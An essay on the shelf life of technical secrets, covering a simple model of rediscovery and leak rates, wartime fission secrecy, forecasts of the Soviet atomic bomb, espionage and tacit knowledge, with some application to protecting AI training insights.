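# How long secrets last in weapons science and in AI research

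## What a secret's shelf life is and how it ends

A technical secret is knowledge of how something works, or how to make it work, that one party keeps from others. Governments have kept such secrets about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and about codes and ciphers. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies keep them about how they train their models. Few holders can expect to keep a technical secret forever, since a rival's scientists can make the same discoveries. Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information* (1993), a treatise on the American system of government secrecy, describes classification as a way to "buy time".

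Experienced observers of military affairs have disagreed about how long secrets last. Hanson Baldwin, a military journalist, held in 1946 that no military secret lasts long. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told newspaper editors in 1948 that the facts contradicted this view. He cited the pulse detection of submarines, which the United States had worked on for years and which was still secret when the Second World War came. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, took a view closer to Baldwin's. It guessed that tightly held information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and it advised against relying on more than one year for vital information. The task force itself used the word "guess" and gave no count of cases.

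The question "how long did the secret last?" has several answers, depending on who has to learn it, what exactly they learn, and whether they can use it.

### Five endings

The shelf life of a secret is the time from a discovery until a given rival also has it, or until it no longer gives an advantage. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the term to AI in July 2026 in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers might protect such insights. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. The study covers methods for training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it cheaply, but not raw data, computing power or the model's weights (its trained parameters).

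Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that four properties determine how hard an insight is to protect: its size and complexity, the number of staff who need access to it, the medium it is stored in (code, documents or someone's memory), and its observability, meaning how much outsiders can tell from the system's behaviour. Two more properties affect what the insight is worth to a thief. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models and hardware. Shelf life depends on whether outside progress will overtake the insight and how long it will take another party to find the same thing. They write that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but they cite no examples.

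Their two questions cover obsolescence and independent rediscovery. A secret can end in three other ways as well.

- Independent rediscovery: a second party reaches the same result without receiving it from the first.
- Leak: the secret passes to outsiders through a spy, a defector, a departing employee or a careless disclosure.
- Inference: outsiders work it out from what they can observe. Quist notes that an adversary can usually watch a new weapon in operation once its owner deploys it, and can deduce some of the classified details from that.
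- Publication: the holder releases the result, or somebody else who has found it does.
- Obsolescence: something better comes along and the secret stops mattering. Quist reports an estimate of about five years for some conventional weapon technologies.

Trade secret law doesn't protect against most of the ways a secret ends. In *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court explained that the law gives no protection against independent invention, accidental disclosure or reverse engineering (working backwards from a finished product). It protects only against theft and breach of confidence.

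### Three clocks

A secret's shelf life is the time until a rival has it. Writers on secrecy often measure different periods, and some measure the time until the public has the secret or until its holder admits it. Shelf life is the hardest of the three to measure, because a rival who has stolen a secret has good reason to keep quiet.

An adversary can learn a secret long before the public does. The Defense Science Board observed that the Soviet Union learned very quickly of American wartime work on nuclear weapons, despite the strictest classification the United States had. The public knew nothing of the work at that time. The Board's task force suspected that classification sometimes hides more from friends than from potential enemies, because friends hold back from spying.

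Official admission follows administrative rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2013), an American official who classifies a document must set a date for its release. If no earlier date is possible, the default is 10 or 25 years, depending on sensitivity, and the government can extend it. The rules have changed many times. Quist records that a 1978 order set a general limit of six years, which the next order, in 1982, dropped. Nuclear weapons information was exempt from the timetable because the Atomic Energy Commission held that no practical time limit could apply to it. A leak does not trigger declassification, and under the 1982 order, information that had already appeared in a newspaper stayed formally classified. Dating the end of a secret by its declassification may therefore overstate its life by decades.

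Secrets may be reaching the public sooner than they used to. Swire (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, argues that secrets which would once have lasted 25 or 50 years have become more prone to leaks. But Swire writes about intelligence agencies and their methods, and a trend in public exposure there is weak evidence about how soon a rival laboratory finds a technique.

### What exactly is secret

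A weapons programme or a research project usually involves three secrets that last for different lengths of time: that a thing is possible, how to do it, and that a programme to do it exists.

The physicist Louis Ridenour explained the underlying difference to a US Senate committee in February 1946. If he thinks of a number and keeps it to himself, nobody can find it out, but others can find out how much uranium-235 a bomb needs without his help. Quist, who reproduces the testimony in the chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, calls the number a subjective secret and the physical quantity an objective one. The existence of a programme is a subjective secret, like the date of an invasion. No experiment will reveal it, so a rival needs a leak or a good inference. Whether something is possible and how to do it are objective secrets, which a rival can discover through its own work.

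The fact that something is possible is harder to keep secret than the method for doing it. One public demonstration shows everybody that it works, even if they don't learn how. The Defense Science Board's task force asserted that nobody had ever managed to keep the truly important discoveries secret, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can be made to work or that hypersonic flight is possible. It wanted secrecy to concentrate on detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. A demonstration also shortens the time that the method stays secret. The task force wrote that some technical information is easy to rediscover once a reasonably sophisticated group decides that the effort is worthwhile, and knowing that something works is a strong reason to make that effort.

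Ridenour thought that scientific secrets had one natural protection: they take long reports that only specialists can read, whereas an invasion date fits into a few words that any thief can understand. Algorithmic insights often lack this protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, and participants in their workshop thought that the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call. This is expert opinion, not measurement. If it is right, such an insight can be stolen as easily as an invasion date and is as open to rediscovery as a physical constant. After a leak, a laboratory also can't change the insight the way a general can change the date.

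### A model of the wait

Simple arithmetic shows how much the number of searchers matters. Suppose that N groups are looking for the same result, that each finds it at a rate of r a year, and that leaks occur at a rate of q a year. The rates add, and the expected wait until the secret ends is

expected wait = 1 / (Nr + q)

Without leaks, four groups at 5% a year each have a combined rate of 0.2 a year and an expected wait of 5 years. Fifty groups at 10% a year each have a combined rate of 5 a year, and the expected wait falls to 2.4 months. These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any particular field. Adding a deliberately high leak rate of 50% a year shortens the wait much more in the first case than in the second.

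| Groups | Rediscovery rate per group | Leak rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% a year | none | 5 years |
| 4 | 5% a year | 50% a year | 1.4 years |
| 50 | 10% a year | none | 2.4 months |
| 50 | 10% a year | 50% a year | 2.2 months |

Guards and vetting can determine how long a secret lasts when few groups are searching for it, but in the crowded field, perfect security would let the holder keep it only about a week longer.

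Actual lifetimes also vary widely around the average. With constant rates, the chance that a secret survives for t years is e<sup>−(Nr+q)t</sup>. A secret with an expected life of 5 years has an 18% chance of being lost within the first year, a 50% chance of being lost within three and a half years, and a 14% chance of lasting more than ten. This makes the Defense Science Board's two figures seem less odd, since a planner can expect a secret to last five years on average and still refuse to count on more than one.

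Quist estimates part of q in an appendix, *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*. He assumes that the chance of a deliberate betrayal rises in proportion to the number of people who know the secret, at roughly 1 in 100,000 for each person with a clearance. Ten thousand insiders would then mean a 10% chance that one of them passes the secret to a foreign government. He warns that the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. It is also based on publicly reported spies, so it leaves out those who were never caught, and it covers no fixed period, so it can't be converted directly into a yearly rate. Carelessness probably adds more to q than betrayal does, because Quist expects careless people to outnumber spies and reckons that leaks through overheard conversation grow with the square of the number of insiders, as the number of possible conversations does.

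The formula assumes that the rates are constant and the groups independent, and real cases break both assumptions. With constant rates, a ten-year-old secret would have the same expected time left as a new one. But r tends to rise as instruments improve and related results accumulate, and it can jump after an existence proof. Fifty laboratories that read the same papers and try the same ideas are equivalent to fewer than fifty independent ones, and a missing instrument or material may stop them all.

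How long a secret lasts also depends on which rivals the holder is worried about. In the first example, the expected wait until any of the four groups succeeds is 5 years. The expected wait for one particular group, searching alone at a rate of 5% a year, is 20 years, and for all four to succeed separately it is nearly 42. If the first group to succeed publishes, both of these longer waits fall to 5 years.

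### Shelf life is not time bought

A secret can last for years without delaying a rival. "Time bought" is how much later a rival gets the capability because of secrecy, and it depends on what else the rival lacks.

Suppose a rival needs 3 years to rediscover a method and 5 years to produce the necessary material. If it must know the method before it can start on the material, it finishes after 8 years, and the secret has delayed it by 3. If it can do both at once, it finishes after 5 years, as it would have if it had known the method from the start, so the secret causes no delay. In that case, a secret delays the rival only by however much longer rediscovery takes than production, so a method that took 7 years to rediscover would cause a delay of 2 years. Most real programmes probably fall between the two cases, since a rival can often start some of the production with a rough idea of the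 method.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, told a congressional committee in October 1945 that some of the so-called secrets were established science and had never been secret. Others were the answers to hundreds of practical problems, which another country could solve with enough money, labour and time. The largest class, in his view, was the skill of American workers and managers. Much of that is tacit knowledge, skill gained by practice that documents do not fully convey, and it would have slowed a rival even if the United States had published every report. Similarly, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a stolen AI training recipe is worth little without the computing power, data and engineers to use it, so the length of an AI company's lead does not show how long its techniques stay secret.

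Quist measures lead time from the moment the information would have reached the adversary without classification. Open knowledge also takes time to travel, so if a rival would have needed a year to notice and absorb a published method, and secrecy keeps it from having the method for 3 years, the secret has added only 2 years of delay. Secrecy can also slow the holder down. The Defense Science Board believed that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and that civilian reactor work sped up after declassification in the mid-1950s. These examples are suggestive at best, because we can't know how those fields would have progressed under continued secrecy. They are still a reason to ask how much of its own progress a holder gives up for each year it delays a rival.

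### Secrets missing from the record

The historical record is a biased source of values for r and q because it omits secrets that never came out. This can make secrets seem much shorter-lived than they are. Suppose a hundred secrets have a true average life of 20 years, and a historian examines them ten years after they began. With constant rates, about 39 will have ended, after an average of 4.6 years. A historian who knows only of those 39 will conclude that secrets last less than five years on average. The Defense Science Board's claim that important discoveries never stay secret has the same weakness, since a discovery that had stayed secret could not have been among its examples.

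Secrets that nobody else was looking for lead to the opposite error. With N at zero and no leaks, the expected wait is infinite, and the holder will credit security. Bush's submarine detection may have stayed secret because security was good or because too few others were trying, and we can't tell which from the fact that it lasted. Counts of multiple discoveries are an obvious source for estimating r, but they seldom record how many groups searched and failed. Better evidence would come from following a fixed set of secrets from the day each began, recording who else was searching, and including the secrets that remain unbroken.

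## Nuclear fission, 1938–1942: what physicists tried to withhold

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones, which releases energy. A neutron, an uncharged particle, can set it off in uranium. If each split releases more neutrons, they can split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which runs slowly in a reactor or explosively in a bomb. Two German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, nine months before war broke out in Europe. Over the next two years, physicists argued about which follow-up results to publish. Their first attempt at secrecy in 1939 failed, but a second in 1940 largely succeeded.

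The findings stayed secret for very different lengths of time.

| Finding | First obtained | What ended the secret | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium can split | Germany, December 1938 | Announcement in Washington, 26 January 1939 | About a month |
| How many neutrons each split releases | New York, mid-March 1939 | The Paris group's own count, sent to *Nature* on 7 April and printed on 22 April | 3 weeks until a rival had it, 5 until everyone did |
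| A reactor is feasible, given the right materials | Four countries, June 1939 to February 1940 | Independent rediscovery | Almost none |
| Carbon absorbs few neutrons | New York, April 1940 | The German army rejected carbon in February 1942, still without the American figure | At least 22 months |
| Plutonium | California, December 1940 | Publication after the war | Over 4½ years until the public had it |

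The plutonium figure is the time to publication, which is only an upper limit on how long a rival physicist would have needed to work out the idea.

### The news of fission

The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's chemical evidence by concluding that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Frisch told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr on 3 January 1939 and confirmed the split with a physical experiment about ten days later. Bohr sailed for the United States on 7 January, hoping to keep the news quiet until the Europeans' papers appeared and secured their priority, but it slipped out at a Princeton meeting on 16 January.

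In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) reconstructed what happened next from letters and laboratory notebooks. A team at Columbia University in New York confirmed fission on 25 January. Bohr and Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee at Columbia, announced it at a conference in Washington the next day, and by 28 January groups at the Carnegie Institution and Johns Hopkins University had also observed it. At Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read about it in a newspaper while having his hair cut, and he and a student observed it the following day.

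Every group had heard the news before confirming it, so these results were not independent rediscoveries. They show how quickly a capability can spread among people who already have the equipment once they learn it is possible. J. Robert Oppenheimer, at Berkeley, first offered a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence, and he was soon talking about power production and bombs. On 27 January, a day after the Washington announcement, the Columbia physicist John Dunning wrote in his notebook that his group had "agreed to keep it rigorously quiet".

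### The neutron count

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of fission. He first applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The secrecy probably did not delay other physicists, because others had the same idea. Badash and colleagues credit the Soviet physicist Landau with it at about the same time, and Dunning wrote in his notebook that he had considered it since 1932–35. After the discovery of fission, a colleague of Frisch's in Copenhagen suggested it too.

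In early 1939 physicists did not yet know whether uranium released neutrons when it split. By mid-March three teams had found that it did: Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski in Paris, and two groups at Columbia, one around Fermi and one around Szilard and Walter Zinn. Drawing on interviews and the physicists' papers, the historian Spencer Weart found in *Scientists with a secret* that no other laboratory was then attempting this kind of experiment, which needed ingenuity and a strong radioactive source. The Paris team published in the same week that the Columbia groups sent off their papers. All three teams had started from the same news in January, so their results came only days apart even though few people were working on the question.

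The number of neutrons was harder to measure. The Columbia group estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible, while the Paris group estimated between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, so the Paris estimate, which reached the world's physicists in April, was too high. It may have alarmed governments more than the correct figure would have.

### Why the appeal for silence failed

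Szilard wanted to keep fission results from Nazi Germany. In 1935 he had already proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous findings only among themselves. Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the subject with him in early 1939.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot, warning that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and saying he would cable if the Americans agreed on any restriction. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that Columbia was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed the idea had been abandoned, and they published.

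Meanwhile German troops had occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold Columbia's papers. Then the French note appeared in *Nature*, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission. If the Americans stayed silent, he argued, Joliot would have to join them, because they could read his results while withholding their own.

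At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Joliot's group in Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish priority, the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. The editor of the *Physical Review* and the Carnegie group joined. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along. Joliot refused, and on 7 April he and his colleagues sent *Nature* their neutron count. The Columbia physicists then released their own papers.

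Weart gives several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in open exchange among scientists. He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and they thought a bomb was many years off.

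A misunderstanding made things worse by convincing the French that the Americans were already letting the important facts out. An American press release of 24 February had reported neutrons from uranium at the Carnegie Institution. These were delayed neutrons, a side effect that Szilard considered harmless, but a second release wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie work. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives a slightly different trigger, a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

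The scheme needed every capable laboratory to take part, so one refusal could end it. Weart thinks the French would have found the plan more plausible coming from a leading figure, so a direct request from Fermi or Bohr might have worked better. The French physicists' technical judgement was also reasonable, since physicists in 1939 imagined a bomb as many tons of natural uranium. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in England, did not calculate until spring 1940 that a few kilograms of the rare isotope (form of the element) uranium-235 would be enough.

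### The programmes that followed

German scientists acted within days of the April paper. At Göttingen, Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on a "uranium burner", and his superior Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, which held a conference on 29 April. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, in Hamburg, wrote separately to the War Office on 24 April to suggest an explosive. By the summer the German army had its own office for nuclear research. In Britain the physicist George Thomson warned the government, and on 26 April a minister asked officials to obtain Belgian uranium. According to Weart, the French work may also have prompted letters from Igor Kurchatov and others to the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

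We can't know how much later these programmes would have begun if the pact had held. Any laboratory with a good enough neutron source could count the neutrons, and Paris and Columbia had each detected them less than two months after hearing about fission. This suggests a delay of months rather than years. Some officials were also interested before the count was published. Columbia contacted the US Navy in mid-March, and Fermi briefed Navy officers on the experiments. German scientists were also open about the possibility of an explosion. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, published a review of fission research that described how uranium might explode.

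### Censorship through the journals

After war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. A US government committee on uranium was almost inactive. When Szilard pressed it about secrecy in April 1940, an admiral at the meeting suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own, finished in February 1940, which concluded that a reactor would probably work. By then physicists elsewhere had reached much the same view. Weart lists the Paris group, Werner Heisenberg in Germany and several Soviet groups among those who found, but did not publish, that a reactor was feasible with a suitable moderator (a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily). Publishing Szilard's paper might still have encouraged others, but Heisenberg had already concluded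 that a reactor was possible and reported his analysis to the German army in December 1939, two months before Szilard finished.

In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication, but on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported producing neptunium, the first step in the process Turner had predicted. They had not seen its connection to fission.

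Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, was organising a remedy. The Smyth Report dates his proposal for a censorship committee to an April meeting of the National Research Council, while Weart dates his action to around the beginning of June. Breit wrote to journal editors and asked them to send fission papers to his committee before publication. The committee reviewed the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates. Within a few weeks the scheme covered American fission research, although the government took no part in it.

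Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed in 1939, although both plans protected priority through the journals. Breit had an official position on a national scientific body, and he needed the cooperation of only American editors, whereas Szilard had needed that of the French. By then France was also collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

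The committee was in place when Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at the University of California discovered plutonium in December 1940. They submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* in Inference (2021). But the McMillan and Abelson letter was already in libraries. A German physicist who read it needed only to add the reasoning that Turner had done before it appeared, so the delay in publication is poor evidence that plutonium stayed secret from Germany throughout the war.

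### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

The best-known claim that this censorship was valuable concerns graphite, a form of carbon. Carbon is useful as a moderator only if it absorbs very few neutrons. In April 1940 Herbert Anderson and Fermi measured how readily a carbon nucleus captures a passing neutron and got 3.0 millibarns. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number. Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request.

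In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, tested graphite made by Siemens and put the absorption of carbon itself at 7.5 millibarns. Bothe concluded that graphite would not work as a moderator. German researchers concentrated instead on heavy water, which was scarce, and never obtained enough of it. Weart argues that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, since it could have led the Germans back to graphite. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work in several countries, also says that Bothe's error led Germany to drop graphite.

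Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account. They translated the German reports and recalculated both countries' measurements with modern data. Their objections are these:

- Heisenberg had already predicted a value of 3 millibarns in 1939, and Bothe's experiment was a test of that prediction.
- The American figure was unreliable. It came close to the modern value of about 3.2 almost certainly by mistake, and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.
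- The Siemens graphite really was poor. It contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and with modern data its total absorption comes to about 7.7 millibarns. A German theorist had calculated that no reactor could work above 7.8.
- Hanle found the boron in April 1941. The German army's review of February 1942 mentioned the impurity and rejected graphite anyway, because it considered a purer product practically impossible to make.

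Bothe misjudged carbon because he attributed to it neutrons that boron in his graphite had absorbed. The Americans nearly made the same mistake. Within two weeks of Bothe's experiment, Fermi measured the impurities in his own graphite by burning it and testing the ash. He too found less absorption than he expected. Szilard suspected that boron had escaped during the burning, but a physicist at the American manufacturer dismissed the idea, as Bothe had in Germany. The Americans overcame the problem only after finding an exceptionally pure petroleum coke (the raw material for graphite) in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42 and giving its processing top industrial priority. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

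If Park and colleagues are right, Bothe could have learned from the American figure in January 1941 that his graphite was at fault. Hanle established this three months later, although Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. Secrecy may therefore have delayed the diagnosis by about three months without delaying a reactor. Park and colleagues' argument from scarcity is less conclusive for 1940, when a published low figure might have made German researchers look harder for pure material. But a better moderator would not necessarily have led to a German bomb. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, historians generally accept Mark Walker's analysis that German officials and scientists did not expect nuclear weapons in time for the war.

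There is also reason to distrust Heisenberg, the source of the story. After the war he blamed Bothe's experiment, and in 1967 he said that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled it. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1% air would have more than doubled the absorption, which doesn't fit Bothe's data.

Withholding results may have misled allies as well as enemies. Members of the Paris group who escaped to England remained committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thinks the American result on carbon could have changed their course too.

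### Flerov notices the missing papers

Stopping publication completely can reveal a secret programme. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and had classified their research, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union first tested one in 1949. This version comes from a short anniversary article in Scientific Russia, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

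Flerov knew the field unusually well, having helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Igor Golovin, an associate of Kurchatov's, later told the American physicist Herbert York that the lack of any American response to this discovery had helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project was under way. This secondhand recollection, which the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes from York's memoir, doesn't establish how much the inference mattered. According to Scientific Russia, Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western project by the time the army released Flerov in 1943, so his letter was not the only warning.

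Published papers had also prompted a Soviet appeal. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941), Maslov relied largely on research published abroad to argue that a chain reaction was possible. About two years after Breit's committee began its work, Flerov inferred from the absence of such papers that somebody was pursuing the physics in secret. The committee had let some harmless papers through, but not enough to hide the gap from a specialist.

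## How long the American atomic monopoly was expected to last, and how long it did

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union exploded its first on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collects American forecasts of when the first Soviet test would come, which ranged from two years to never. The forecasters disagreed mainly about whether the Soviet Union lacked knowledge, industry or uranium.

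### What the forecasters thought the Soviets lacked

In June 1945 a group of scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent the Secretary of War a paper now known as the *Franck Report* (1945). They thought other nations might need three or four years after the first demonstration to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. They wrote that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years, whatever the United States did to conceal it. They also doubted that a monopoly on uranium ore would hold, because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, would probably find some of its own.

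General Groves, who ran the project, thought industry was the Soviets' main obstacle. In September 1945 he told the War Department that they would need 3 years for the science and 5 years of major effort for the industrial problems, or 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy, and thought 20 more likely. Groves also knew, as most forecasters did not, that an Anglo-American body called the Combined Development Trust had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium.

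The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe wrote in 1946 that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years. They weighed each country's motives, scientific talent, technology and access to uranium, but they saw no essential secret to steal, according to *World War III Preview*, Time's review of the book containing their estimate. The review also reported that the chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union and thought highly of its scientists, believed three years might be enough.

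Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concentrated on uranium. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces their estimates from October 1946, when they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. William Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, found that they gave mid-1953 again about three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

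| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | June 1945 | 3–4 years after the first demonstration | Time to repeat the work |
| Groves | September–November 1945 | 5–20 years | Industry |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | About 1951 | Several, but no essential secret |
| Langmuir | 1946 | About 1949 | Not stated |
| CIA and other agencies | July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | Uranium and heavy water |

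Langmuir got the year right, and the Franck Report came close, although its phrase "overcome our present head start" could mean several things besides a first test. Gordin thinks forecasters seldom specified whether they meant a working reactor, one explosion or a stockpile. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949.

The CIA's error came partly from misreading the information it had. In early 1947 an informant reported that a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany was shipping 30 tons a month of a purified material used in processing uranium, when the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That was enough to process far more uranium than the Soviets were thought to have. The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys over this report and concluded that the programme must be going badly. But the Soviets had been mining new deposits in the Urals since 1946.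 By July 1949 American intelligence also had proof of a large Soviet effort to make heavy water, according to a State Department note on that month's estimate, but the analysts treated the heavy water supply as another limit on how soon the Soviets could build a bomb.

Gordin points out that the people with the most access to secrets tended to give the longest forecasts. Groves was right that ore and industry would slow the Soviets more than physics would, but he didn't foresee how far Stalin could force an impoverished economy to serve one project. The physicists who gave shorter estimates were therefore closer on the date, but they had no better account of what would delay the Soviets.

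### The stolen design and the Smyth Report

By September 1941 Soviet intelligence knew that the West was working on a bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American weapons, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, places this before the first test, so the Soviets had the design before anybody knew that it would work.

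The United States itself released some of the remaining information. Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant had urged selective release as early as September 1944 because, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, they believed a free country could not keep the secret for long. The Smyth Report, the official account published in 1945, followed this approach. Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the report covered the uranium bomb at length but had little on the plutonium bomb. He counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the project's real secrets.

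Historians cannot directly measure how much time espionage saved, and the evidence fits anything from a few months to about two years. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, said that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments despite having Fuchs's papers. His account suggests a small saving, though he had an interest in crediting his own people. The high estimate comes from forecasts by Seitz and Bethe, and by Leo Szilard in October 1945, which pointed to about 1951. Gordin finds that none of these forecasts explicitly allowed for spies. But they didn't allow for Stalin's mobilisation of the economy either, so espionage probably explains only part of the two-year gap between forecast and test. The Soviet test cannot count as an independent rediscovery, because Khariton's group had begun its own design but chose to copy the American one, which seemed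 safer. Repeating an experiment to confirm a stolen answer also differs from finding the answer, since the stolen papers show which experiments are worth doing.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment to learn how far a small country could get toward a bomb without stealing secrets. The name refers to the question of which country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the US government has declassified about the experiment.

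The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None had worked on nuclear weapons. They could use the open literature, unclassified technical help and the laboratory's computers, but not classified information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, in case an expert's facial expression revealed something.

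The laboratory had planned for one year. The physicists finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and put the design through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They learned the result only after their final briefing. Dobson recalled that James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. A State Department announcement from the time also called the design workable. The government still withholds the experiment's detailed conclusions, so outsiders can't check how the laboratory reached this judgement.

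Three physicists took about three years to rediscover a design from public sources. They knew such a weapon could work, and they had two decades of publications on explosives and reactors that nobody had in 1943. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and put these three in the top quartile of American physics doctorates. The three also noted possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature, so the experiment was a slightly less clean test of what could be learned from public sources.

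The exercise also left out most of what makes a bomb programme slow. The physicists produced no fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion), made no parts and tested no device. They estimated in their report that a plant to produce the plutonium would typically cost $60 million to build and would need several hundred people and about $10 million a year to run. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, had guessed in 1942 that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The experiment makes that guess look reasonable, but Los Alamos ended up with a technical staff of about 3,000.

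### What documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, attribute the growth of that staff to the amount of practical skill the work required. They argue that much of this skill is tacit and stays with the people who have it, so a new programme has to recreate it even if it has the documents. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would become, in a qualified sense, uninvented.

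MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws two predictions from its version of this argument. The first is that recreating the skill should take about as much effort as creating it did. The second is that attempts to copy a weapon should run into trouble and may produce something different. The Soviet case fits the first prediction. Khariton's team took four years to build a bomb after receiving Fuchs's papers, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken, and he needed many times the 70 people he first asked for. The resulting bomb differed only slightly from the American one.

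Livermore's early history is also evidence that copying is hard, but only weak evidence. Its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, and their first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, but they had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which counts against a strong version of their view. They don't rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly.

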